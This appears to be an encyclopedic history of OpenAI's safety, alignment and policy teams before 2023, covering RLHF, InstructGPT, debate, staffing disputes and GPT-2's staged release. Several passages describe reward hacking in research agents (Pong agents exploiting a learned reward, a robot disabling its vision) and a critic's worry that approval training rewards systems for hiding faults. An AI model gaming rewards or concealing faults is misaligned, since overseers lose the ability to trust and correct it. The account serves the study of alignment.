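# OpenAI's safety organization before the 2023 division into Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment

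## OpenAI and its safety work before 2023: an outline

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015), and their backers had committed $1 billion. The founding announcement listed a research director, a chief technology officer and seven other founding engineers and scientists, but gave none of them responsibility for safety. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, did warn that human-level AI could do society enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly.

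In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit's board remained in control (OpenAI, 2019). In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that the money was for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Brockman described as a system able to master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert.

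In March 2019 OpenAI still described its work as developing new technology, with no commercial products. In June 2020 it opened an API (application programming interface), a paid service that let outside developers send text to its language model GPT-3 and use the replies in their own software. OpenAI (2020) called this its first commercial product. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought its models to the general public.

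In March 2019, OpenAI's roughly 100 employees worked in three areas: capabilities (making AI systems able to do more), safety (keeping those systems aligned with human values) and policy (how society should govern them). Once OpenAI had products and customers, it also needed people to police those customers, and by 2022 two product-side teams, Applied Safety and Trust and Safety, worked alongside the alignment researchers and the policy research group.

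During 2023 OpenAI came to describe its safety work as divided among three teams. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. That month, OpenAI and six other companies made safety, security and trust pledges at the White House, known as the voluntary commitments. The Preparedness team followed in October. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes its task as measuring and forecasting catastrophic risks from frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the capability of the most advanced existing ones. The Safety Systems team, in place by December, handled the safe deployment of current models.

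The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* divided the work roughly by how far off each risk seems to be: present products, the next models, and future superintelligence. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), the head of the Preparedness team, sorted the teams by the source of the harm. Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment about bad AIs, and Preparedness about what bad people could do with AI as it improved. Neither scheme covers every team, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also lists Security and Policy Research.

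### One dangerous answer, four kinds of work

The following example illustrates how OpenAI divided its safety work before 2023. Suppose that in 2022 a small company runs a chat application on one of OpenAI's models. A user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the model gives working instructions.

An alignment researcher, who does technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, would see a defect in what the model has learned. A model like GPT-3 has learned only to continue text plausibly, so it may answer a request for instructions by providing them. The usual remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare two answers to the same request, such as a recipe and a refusal, and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Further training then pushes the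 language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so it learns to refuse if raters consistently prefer the refusal.

OpenAI called this kind of work on the models it deploys practical alignment. Scalable alignment deals with cases where raters cannot reliably compare answers. If a rater cannot tell whether a long chemical procedure is harmless, for example, the reward model is trained on guesses. Researchers therefore look for methods that do not depend on unaided human judgment, such as training models to point out the flaws in an answer.

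The model in the example did exactly what its user intended and failed only by the standards of OpenAI and everyone else. Somebody therefore has to decide whose intentions count and which requests the model should refuse, and RLHF does not settle either question.

Policy research handled part of the question. This group studied misuse, release decisions, social effects and the governance of AI, and was separate from lobbying and from the enforcement of product rules. A policy researcher would ask how much the answer helps a would-be poisoner beyond what a search engine and a chemistry textbook provide, and, if it does help, whether OpenAI should release the model at all and to whom first. The group might recruit chemists for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The findings could go into a system card, a document published with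 a model that describes its risks, tests and safeguards. From 2021, models above a certain capability threshold also had to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviews deployments.

Applied safety, the product-side work of screening uses of OpenAI's models and building safeguards for them, dealt with the chat application itself. When OpenAI launched the API, it required every application to pass a review before going live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. Applications that let anyone generate any text were the hardest to approve. A developer could make an application safer by filtering the output, restricting the topics, capping the length of replies or having a person check them. In the example, a filter might have caught the instructions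 before the user saw them, or reviewers might have sent the application back months earlier.

Trust and safety dealt with users and the companies running the applications. Its staff wrote and enforced rules on how customers could use a product, a practice AI companies adopted from social media companies. In a case involving weapons, they would check the relevant rules, trace the account, decide whether to warn or ban its owner, and look for others doing the same thing. From the start, OpenAI reserved the right to cut off uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, as well as applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their users.

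Banning an account is faster than retraining the model but stops only that account, while retraining changes the model for everybody. The people who watched customers also saw misuse that OpenAI's early risk assessments had played down. In a post on language-model misuse, OpenAI reported that those assessments had given much attention to influence operations, whereas the cases it found in real use included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

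### The headcount of August 2022

OpenAI published no organization chart. The best surviving description of its structure is *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post that Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, wrote in August 2022 for readers worried about AI risk. He sorted the company's researchers loosely into three groups and estimated that they made up around half the organization. His figures imply a total staff of about 290 and are the basis for the percentages below.

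| Group | Researchers | Share of researchers | Approximate share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 100 | 69% | 34% |
| Alignment research | 30 | 21% | 10% |
| Policy research | 15 | 10% | 5% |
| Total | 145 | 100% | 50% |

OpenAI had more than three capabilities researchers for every alignment researcher, and alignment and policy together made up about 15% of the company. Hilton listed the impression that most OpenAI researchers worked on capabilities among the accurate ones.

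Hilton counted only OpenAI's research staff, who did machine learning and policy research. In a reply under the post, he explained that OpenAI distinguished them from applied staff, who worked on commercial activities. The table therefore excludes the product-side safety teams and the people who worked on product fixes, such as altering users' prompts to reduce bias in the output. Nobody seems to have published a figure for this product-side work in 2022.

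A later number gives some idea of what a broader count includes, but it doesn't supply the missing earlier figure. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, board member Zico Kolter put the company's safety staff at about 200, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His count included people working on guardrails, evaluations, investigations and rules for model behaviour. Comparing his 200 with Hilton's 45 alignment and policy researchers would exaggerate the growth, because Kolter's count includes kinds of work that Hilton's leaves out.

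Hilton also saw useful safety work outside his two research categories. He named seven teams whose work seemed to him useful for reducing existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final): Alignment, RL (reinforcement learning, or training models by reward), Human Data (collecting people's judgments for training), Policy Research, Security, Applied Safety, and Trust and Safety. He marked the list as a personal opinion, but it is still good evidence that these teams existed under these names in August 2022.

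### Thirty people or ten

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Hilton posted, disputed the figure of 30. He guessed that OpenAI had around 10 full-time equivalents doing safety work, maybe a bit fewer, but said he might be wrong. Ten would be about 7% of Hilton's total of 145 researchers, compared with about 21% for Hilton's figure.

Some of the gap may arise because Hilton counted people, while Habryka counted someone who spent half of their effort on safety as half a person. But Habryka's stated reason was that he considered most of the projects Hilton had cited as alignment research to be capabilities research. The two most important to his argument were InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and WebGPT, a version that searched the web to answer questions. WebGPT's training rewarded answers that people rated highly.

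Habryka saw some safety lessons in InstructGPT but called it almost entirely capabilities research. He thought WebGPT was actively harmful, describing it as "reinforcement learning on the internet", and expected it to draw others towards AI systems that act in the world and are hard to supervise. Hilton replied that he had led WebGPT and had wanted to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models whose work they cannot easily check). Another commenter pointed out that several of the InstructGPT paper's authors clearly cared about safety, whatever the net effect of their work. Habryka wrote that he was surprised by how much safety-minded people had driven WebGPT, and that he would be more hesitant to guess at motives. A defender of WebGPT argued that it did little to accelerate AI, because almost all the acceleration came from products that brought in money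 and from training larger models.

Hilton's count of 30 is fair if one classifies projects by what their researchers were trying to do, and it is the better guide to how OpenAI organized its staff. Habryka's number is a judgment about what that staff achieved. Whether their work makes a catastrophe less likely on balance depends on one's views about how AI will develop, which a headcount can't settle. InstructGPT is hard to classify by either standard, because the training that teaches a model to refuse the question about poisonous gas also makes it more helpful and easier to sell. Excluding InstructGPT omits the most direct technical remedy in the example, but including it counts a commercial improvement as safety work.

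### What the evidence is worth

OpenAI's posts are dated and first-hand, which makes them the best source for what the company announced and when. They are weaker on what happened afterward. The 2019 post on OpenAI LP and the announcements of Superalignment and Preparedness also invite readers to apply for jobs, and a company recruiting safety researchers has reason to describe its safety work favorably. The 2019 post names three areas of work but doesn't give the size of any of them.

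The team sizes come from staff accounts, which reflect their writers' loyalties. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, both reviewed Hilton's draft. In March 2026 Hilton wrote in an added note that many of its claims no longer held, and that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". That warning applies most to the passages about what the leadership believed and intended. The headcount is more reliable because Jan Leike, who led the alignment work and later became a public critic of the company, also gave feedback on the draft.

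Witnesses at the 2026 trial testified under oath and faced cross-examination, but the parties chose them. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, called by Musk's lawyers, described OpenAI as "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and more product-focused over time. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary. The article also says she joined the "AGI readiness team" in 2021, but Hilton's 2022 list includes no team of that name, so the reporter may well have used a later team name for her earlier job.

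Witnesses may also have misremembered events. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, still an OpenAI employee, testified about a February 2018 staff meeting of 50 to 60 people more than eight years after it took place. The jury found for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but a verdict on Musk's claims does not establish that each witness remembered teams and dates correctly.

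Press reports cover matters that OpenAI did not announce, often at second hand. A short item from December 2023, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), relayed a report by The Information that the three new teams were replacing the trust and safety division, whose head had stepped down in July. This conflicts with OpenAI's announcement that July, which described Superalignment as drawing on the previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company, in addition to the existing work on current models. A similar conflict arose in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story, then added the company's flat denial and an admission that TNW had not asked for comment first. Both sides agreed that senior staff in other teams were now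 responsible for the work on biological and cyber risks, but they disagreed about whether a team still existed.

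## The alignment researchers, 2016 to early 2023

OpenAI took its first alignment agenda from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Of the paper's six authors, only John Schulman was then at OpenAI. His co-author Dario Amodei left Google Brain for OpenAI about a month after the paper appeared, and two other co-authors, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, joined the staff later.

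The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designer may reward the wrong thing. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Or the designer may know what they want but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds. Amodei and colleagues called this scalable oversight. The learning itself may also go wrong, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or applies habits learned in the office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

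The paper deliberately set superintelligence aside. Amodei and his co-authors thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and they wanted problems on which people could run experiments immediately. Amodei took the same approach at OpenAI. When Wiblin (2017) asked him about safety research in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he recommended practical problems that give feedback today and whose solutions researchers can extend as the technology develops.

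Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that the team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time. Christiano had been an intern and became a full-time employee around the time the staff reached 45, according to OpenAI's *Team update*. They did mostly technical work, but also thought a little about how AI laboratories might cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei also said that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and that his safety work might even speed it up, though he expected the effect to be minor. Five years later, the main dispute about his team's work was over this effect.

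### Learning a reward from comparisons

The team's most influential result, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), came out in June 2017, a month before that interview. It addressed a basic difficulty with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody first has to write a program that computes the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to do it for scrambling an egg. A person could watch and give the reward instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to score all of it would be far too expensive.

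Christiano and colleagues, three of whom worked at DeepMind, trained a second model to stand in for the person. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent (the system in training) acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behavior that the reward model scores highly.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
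3. Further training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the choices people have made so far.

The link between scores and choices is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one clip to another. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over the first clip, and $R_2$ the same sum for the second. Then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

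The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when they are equal and rises towards 100% as clip 1's sum increases relative to clip 2's. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose a simulated one-legged robot is meant to learn a backflip. In clip 1 it jumps straight up, and the reward model gives the clip a total of 2. In clip 2 it tips over backwards, for a total of 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the model predicts that a person will choose clip 1 with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. But the rater prefers clip 2, because tipping backwards is at least the start of a flip. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Had the rater chosen clip 1, it would have been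 only 0.31. Training changes the model to reduce such penalties, so it lowers the score of clip 1 and raises that of clip 2. If the totals move to 1.6 and 1.4, the predicted chance of clip 1 drops to 55% and the penalty to about 0.80. After several hundred comparisons, the model gives higher scores to whatever the rater regards as progress towards a backflip.

Raters also press the wrong button sometimes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps any prediction from going above 95%. Without that ceiling, one careless answer about an obvious pair could distort the model badly.

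The robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons trained the agent nearly as well as the true reward did. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agent learned something in most of the seven games, but it never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

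Reward hacking still occurred when the reward came from people. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then left the agent to train without further feedback, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimized that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced the problem because raters could mark down the strange behavior once it appeared.

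All of this depends on a rater who can recognize good behavior by looking at it. The team spent much of the next three years on tasks where raters can't do this, such as evaluating a long chemical procedure.

### Four subteams and an uncertain chain of command

Amodei was still "Team Lead for Safety Research" in November 2017, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). According to a forum commenter's summary of his LinkedIn profile, he held that job until 2018, when he became director of research, and later vice president. He then set OpenAI's overall research direction and led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

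The clearest description of what he left behind is in *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), slides from April 2019 by Geoffrey Irving, a researcher on the team. They show what Irving called a partial structure of the company, with capability, safety and policy side by side and four subteams under safety. The slides don't name the leaders, so the last column below comes from other sources.

| Subteam, April 2019 | What it worked on | Who led it |
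|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Learning what people want by asking them questions | Irving, later Christiano |
| Clarity | Interpreting what happens inside a neural network | Probably Olah |
| Foresight | Predicting how neural networks change with scale | Probably Sam McCandlish |
| Robustness | Uncertainty, safe exploration and inputs that trigger bad behavior | Unknown |

Irving's place in the table is based on LawZero's biography *Geoffrey Irving*, which gives no dates. Olah's is a safe guess, because Hilton's 2022 post named him as the leader of interpretability research, which was Clarity's subject. McCandlish's is a weaker guess, based on a commenter under that post who believed he had built the team that studied scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power.

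Accounts of Christiano's role differ. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, wrote in 2026 that he had led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's title in late 2017 and with Irving's leadership of Reflection. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Christiano, said that he "eventually" ran the language model alignment team, which fits the other evidence better. The Foundation seems to have treated several jobs as one.

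The same commenter found that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, described herself on LinkedIn as a vice president who had overseen the safety and policy teams. At the end of 2020, therefore, the Reflection team most likely reported to Christiano, and he to her. Her brother was in charge of research and, according to OpenAI, set its direction together with Ilya Sutskever. No document shows whether he had any formal authority over the safety teams by then, but he was an author of Reflection's 2020 paper on summarizing text.

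Reflection worried mainly that human feedback would stop working once AI systems became better than their raters. Irving proposed having AI systems help with supervision, and he described two closely related methods.

In amplification, a person who has to grade an answer first asks the AI system smaller questions and bases the grade on its replies. In debate, two AI agents take turns making statements, perhaps 20 to 100 in total, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets one point and the loser gets minus one. For the chemical procedure that a rater can't judge, one debater argues that it is harmless and the other points to a single step that gives off a toxic gas, so the rater has to check only that step.

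Irving supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the human judge is an algorithm that can do only a modest (technically, polynomial) amount of checking. If both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can reach the right answer to every problem in the class PSPACE, meaning all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think this class is vastly larger than what the judge could check alone. Amplification reaches the same class by using nested questions instead of debate turns.

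Real debaters don't play perfectly, and Irving gave an example of what can go wrong. Alice says there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob replies that he can't find one but they may still exist. Under the idealized rules Alice should win, which is absurd, because Bob's failure is evidence only if he is good at finding swans, and the judge may have no way to know whether he is.

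Irving and Christiano also guessed that debate can align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge's reasoning and morality are above some threshold. Below it, debate would make no progress or end in disaster. Irving thought humans might be near the threshold, which made it urgent to measure the quality of human judgment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, argued for doing so, and OpenAI tried to hire social scientists for this work. By the second half of 2019, part of the group was calling itself "Reflection-Humans". *Writeup*, by Barnes and Christiano, described its research on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in a field the evaluators did not know.

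Debates in words required a model that could argue in language, which tied the safety team to the company's push for larger language models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving later recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions and had decided to make the models stronger. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, includes both remarks. Its writer understood that Irving had supported this strategy and that Christiano had opposed it internally. OpenAI's former head of safety led the work on GPT-3, which followed in 2020.

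### The departures of December 2020

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told Perry in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* that it began with seven people who moved over together from OpenAI.

The same announcement put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. Altman said making AI safer was a key part of her new job. OpenAI presented the change as a closer integration of research, product and safety. It also made one executive responsible for both the alignment researchers' work and selling the models.

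How much the Anthropic split weakened OpenAI's safety work depends on which researchers are counted. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton rejected the claim that most of the alignment people had left for Anthropic. He wrote that the main alignment group at the time of the split, apart from interpretability, was the Reflection team, which OpenAI later renamed the Alignment team. Of its seven members, four still worked at OpenAI in August 2022 and none worked at Anthropic.

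Habryka thought this was literally true but misleading. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety and then worked in other jobs, often as engineers. They disagreed strongly with the leadership, mostly about safety, and a substantial number left. Some went to Anthropic, some to the research organization Redwood, and some, like Christiano, set up on their own. Habryka added that he might be wrong about the details. Another commenter searched public profiles and found a dozen people besides Dario Amodei who had moved to Anthropic by 2022. They included Daniela Amodei, Olah, McCandlish, Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jack Clark, the policy director. This commenter too warned against reading much into the list, which recorded departures but did not systematically record new hires.

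On Irving's chart, Hilton's seven people made up one of the four safety subteams of 2019. Clarity lost Olah, and Hilton confirmed that most interpretability research at OpenAI then stopped, because most of Olah's colleagues who stayed had moved to other work. Foresight's probable leader also left, as did the executive who had overseen all the safety teams. OpenAI kept the core of its work on human feedback but lost much of its other safety work. The surviving team's leader had also left. Hilton later regretted raising the split. He had wanted to show that OpenAI could still do alignment research, and thought he should have said so without mentioning Anthropic.

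Jan Leike took over from Christiano in January 2021. He had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind and had since developed recursive reward modeling, a relative of amplification and debate in which AI systems trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the group's work was by then moving in two directions. Some members had begun applying human feedback to the models OpenAI was selling, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead and that later became a separate team. Others worked on tasks where a person needs an AI system's help with the subtasks. In 2022 Hilton called these practical and scalable alignment, and wrote that the two sides worked closely together. He counted 30 alignment researchers by then, but he classified people by the kind of project they worked on, so comparing that figure with the earlier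 seven overstates the growth.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper that made the group well known, lists Lowe and Leike as team leads. It describes how the researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, after testing how well each could spot sensitive or harmful text. The training had three stages.

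Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the labelers made up others.

**Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learned from these comparisons to score answers. It used the 2017 formula, but with a single score for a whole answer instead of a sum of scores over a clip.

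**Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered about 31,000 further customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores. No person rated anything at this stage. That invites the trouble seen in Pong, where an agent exploits the gaps in a learned reward, so Ouyang and colleagues charged the model for drifting away from its stage-one version. The quantity it maximized was roughly

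$$r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the probability that the current model gives the answer, $\pi_0$ the probability that the stage-one model gave it, and $\beta$ a number that sets the strength of the charge. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as before loses about 0.7 points. A strange answer that happens to please the reward model has to earn back that much before training favors it.

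Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples of the desired behavior in its prompt. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A second set of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the original 40.

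The results on harm were much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. Bias did not improve. The instructions to labelers were partly responsible. When a user asked for something harmful, labelers judging the training data were told to put helpfulness first, because the researchers had left the hard decisions about refusals for later. In the final evaluation, labelers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. RLHF can also teach a model to refuse, but in early 2022 OpenAI had mainly used it to teach models to do what users asked. This version of InstructGPT would probably have tried to help a user who asked how to make a poisonous gas at home.

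### How alignment became part of the product

InstructGPT tied the alignment researchers' work to OpenAI's business. Customers supplied most of the prompts while trying out earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface, where they repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used for training. The finished models were then released to customers. Ouyang and colleagues considered this a scientific gain because they could see what worked for people with real tasks, whereas earlier alignment research had focused on theory, toy environments and public test sets.

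Training the largest InstructGPT also took little computing, under 2% of what had gone into GPT-3, and it did more for users than making the model 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training bigger models. No safety team at OpenAI had been able to make that argument before, and anyone running the company for profit would have accepted it.

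The researchers also wanted aligned models to perform well because developers would be tempted to use unaligned ones if alignment made performance much worse. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training back into the third stage removed most of the loss, which made the method more attractive to anyone who cared only about performance.

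The paper openly acknowledges a drawback of this approach, which was that customers and contractors now helped define what "aligned" meant. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions. Most of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks. A customer might also want something that is bad for its users, such as a model that keeps them on a platform as long as possible.

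*What just happened?* argues that the series of RLHF papers differs little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done. Its main example is ChatGPT. One researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to the writer as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it inherited much of WebGPT's code as well as techniques from InstructGPT. The alignment researchers had thus supplied much of the method behind a product that drew many billions of dollars into AI.

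Christiano has defended the work on two grounds. He thinks it is hard to make progress on the more difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. He also thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues, with no reinforcement learning. Against the second point, *What just happened?* cites the result that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat a 175-billion-parameter model, and states that the larger model had already been through imitation training. This misreads the result, because the larger model was the original GPT-3. The imitation-trained model was the baseline for the other models in the same chart. Better evidence against Christiano's point, also in the InstructGPT paper, is that labelers preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-trained baseline about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning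 clearly improved the product, but no experiment shows whether the public would have cared about the difference in November 2022.

The underlying disagreement is about timing. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would have let people underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they noticed. The critic replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, and that the same reasoning could excuse speeding up almost anything. The reply seems right as a general rule. Christiano's argument holds only if something else, such as the supply of chips, would have limited progress anyway, and the critic points out that investors have since spent heavily to remove that limit.

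### The plan of August 2022

In August 2022 OpenAI published a general account of its approach to alignment research. The plan had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and finally training them to do alignment research themselves. InstructGPT was the main achievement of the first part.

Under the second, OpenAI had trained models to write critiques of answers and to summarize whole books. Few raters have time to read a book to grade one summary, so the book model used a simple form of amplification. It summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book, which let a rater judge any single step by reading a few pages.

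The third part existed only as a goal. Hilton's post calls it an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The idea was to build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, and to leave the hardest problems to researchers working with its help. The plan relied on the belief that people can check such research much more easily than they can produce it. According to the plan, a system doing this work would not need unrestricted internet access.

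A commenter on Hilton's post objected that nobody at OpenAI had publicly explained why human feedback plus amplification should be enough to safely train a system that could solve alignment. The announcement used the phrase "we believe" four times without giving reasons. The complaint was fair. InstructGPT shows that feedback from 40 contractors can improve a model's answers to everyday requests, though the contractors disagreed about a quarter of the time even on these. It provides very little evidence about whether experts could spot a subtle error, or a deliberate one, in research by a system that knows more than they do.

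Another critic argued that the most dangerous failures look fine in training and appear only once a system is powerful, so a team that learns by fixing visible problems will miss them. The critic added that training on human approval may make this worse, because it rewards a system for hiding its faults as well as for not having any. Hilton answered that OpenAI's leaders knew most of these arguments and had come to different conclusions. Richard Ngo, who worked on OpenAI's policy side, disagreed that researchers would miss such failures. He expected them to see plenty of examples in time but not to know how to fix them.

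The August plan answers one of these grounds for pessimism better than the other. Thousands of tireless AI researchers would be a real help if the problem is that people won't know how to fix the failures they see. They would be less useful if failures stay hidden until too late, because the AI researchers might have the same hidden faults as the systems they were studying, and the people checking their work wouldn't notice in time.

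Hilton reported in the same post that Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun to spend half his time on safety, and that the leadership had told staff at several recent company meetings that safety efforts would need to grow. The post is the only contemporary source for Sutskever's shift, but it is consistent with his leading the Superalignment team with Leike within a year. There is no record of what he did with that time in 2022.

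By early 2023, OpenAI already had much of what it would announce that July as Superalignment. Leike had a team, and the plan to build an automated alignment researcher was the third part of the August 2022 program. The methods for supervising systems smarter than their supervisors went back to the amplification and debate proposals of around 2018. Interpretability was the largest gap. Superalignment's program called for automated searches of a model's internals for signs of trouble, but OpenAI had let most of its interpretability work lapse when Olah left.

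## The policy research group, 2018 to early 2023

OpenAI's policy team started small, under Jack Clark, the company's policy director. Miles Brundage joined it as a research scientist in 2018, after a doctorate on the social side of science and technology and a research post at Oxford. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave his later titles as Head of Policy Research and Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He probably took over from Clark around the time Clark left for Anthropic, but he gave no date.

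Bylines give only a rough idea of who else belonged to the group, because they mix policy staff with the people who trained the models. The May 2019 update on GPT-2 lists Brundage, Clark and Amanda Askell (Irving's co-author on the paper about social scientists) beside Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who worked on the model. By August 2022 the group had about 15 researchers and a subgroup called Governance, which advised OpenAI's leadership on how to avoid existential risk. Daniel Kokotajlo probably belonged to Governance. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes him as a former governance researcher. None of the subgroup's advice from 2022 seems to be public, so it is hard to say whether the leadership followed it.

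Policy research was probably less separate in 2019 from public policy, which meant dealing with governments on the company's behalf. The policy team was too small for much specialization, and OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media that June, halfway through the release of GPT-2. Brundage later argued that some policy research is better done outside a company, since people are right to be suspicious of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He still thought OpenAI needed people on the inside to push for good policy positions.

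### GPT-2 in four stages

The group's first large case was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could write a review to match a chosen star rating.

Anyone who wanted a thousand fake reviews had to pay people to write them, and the worry was that a model like GPT-2 could produce them almost for free. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing as likely malicious uses. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published only a much smaller version.

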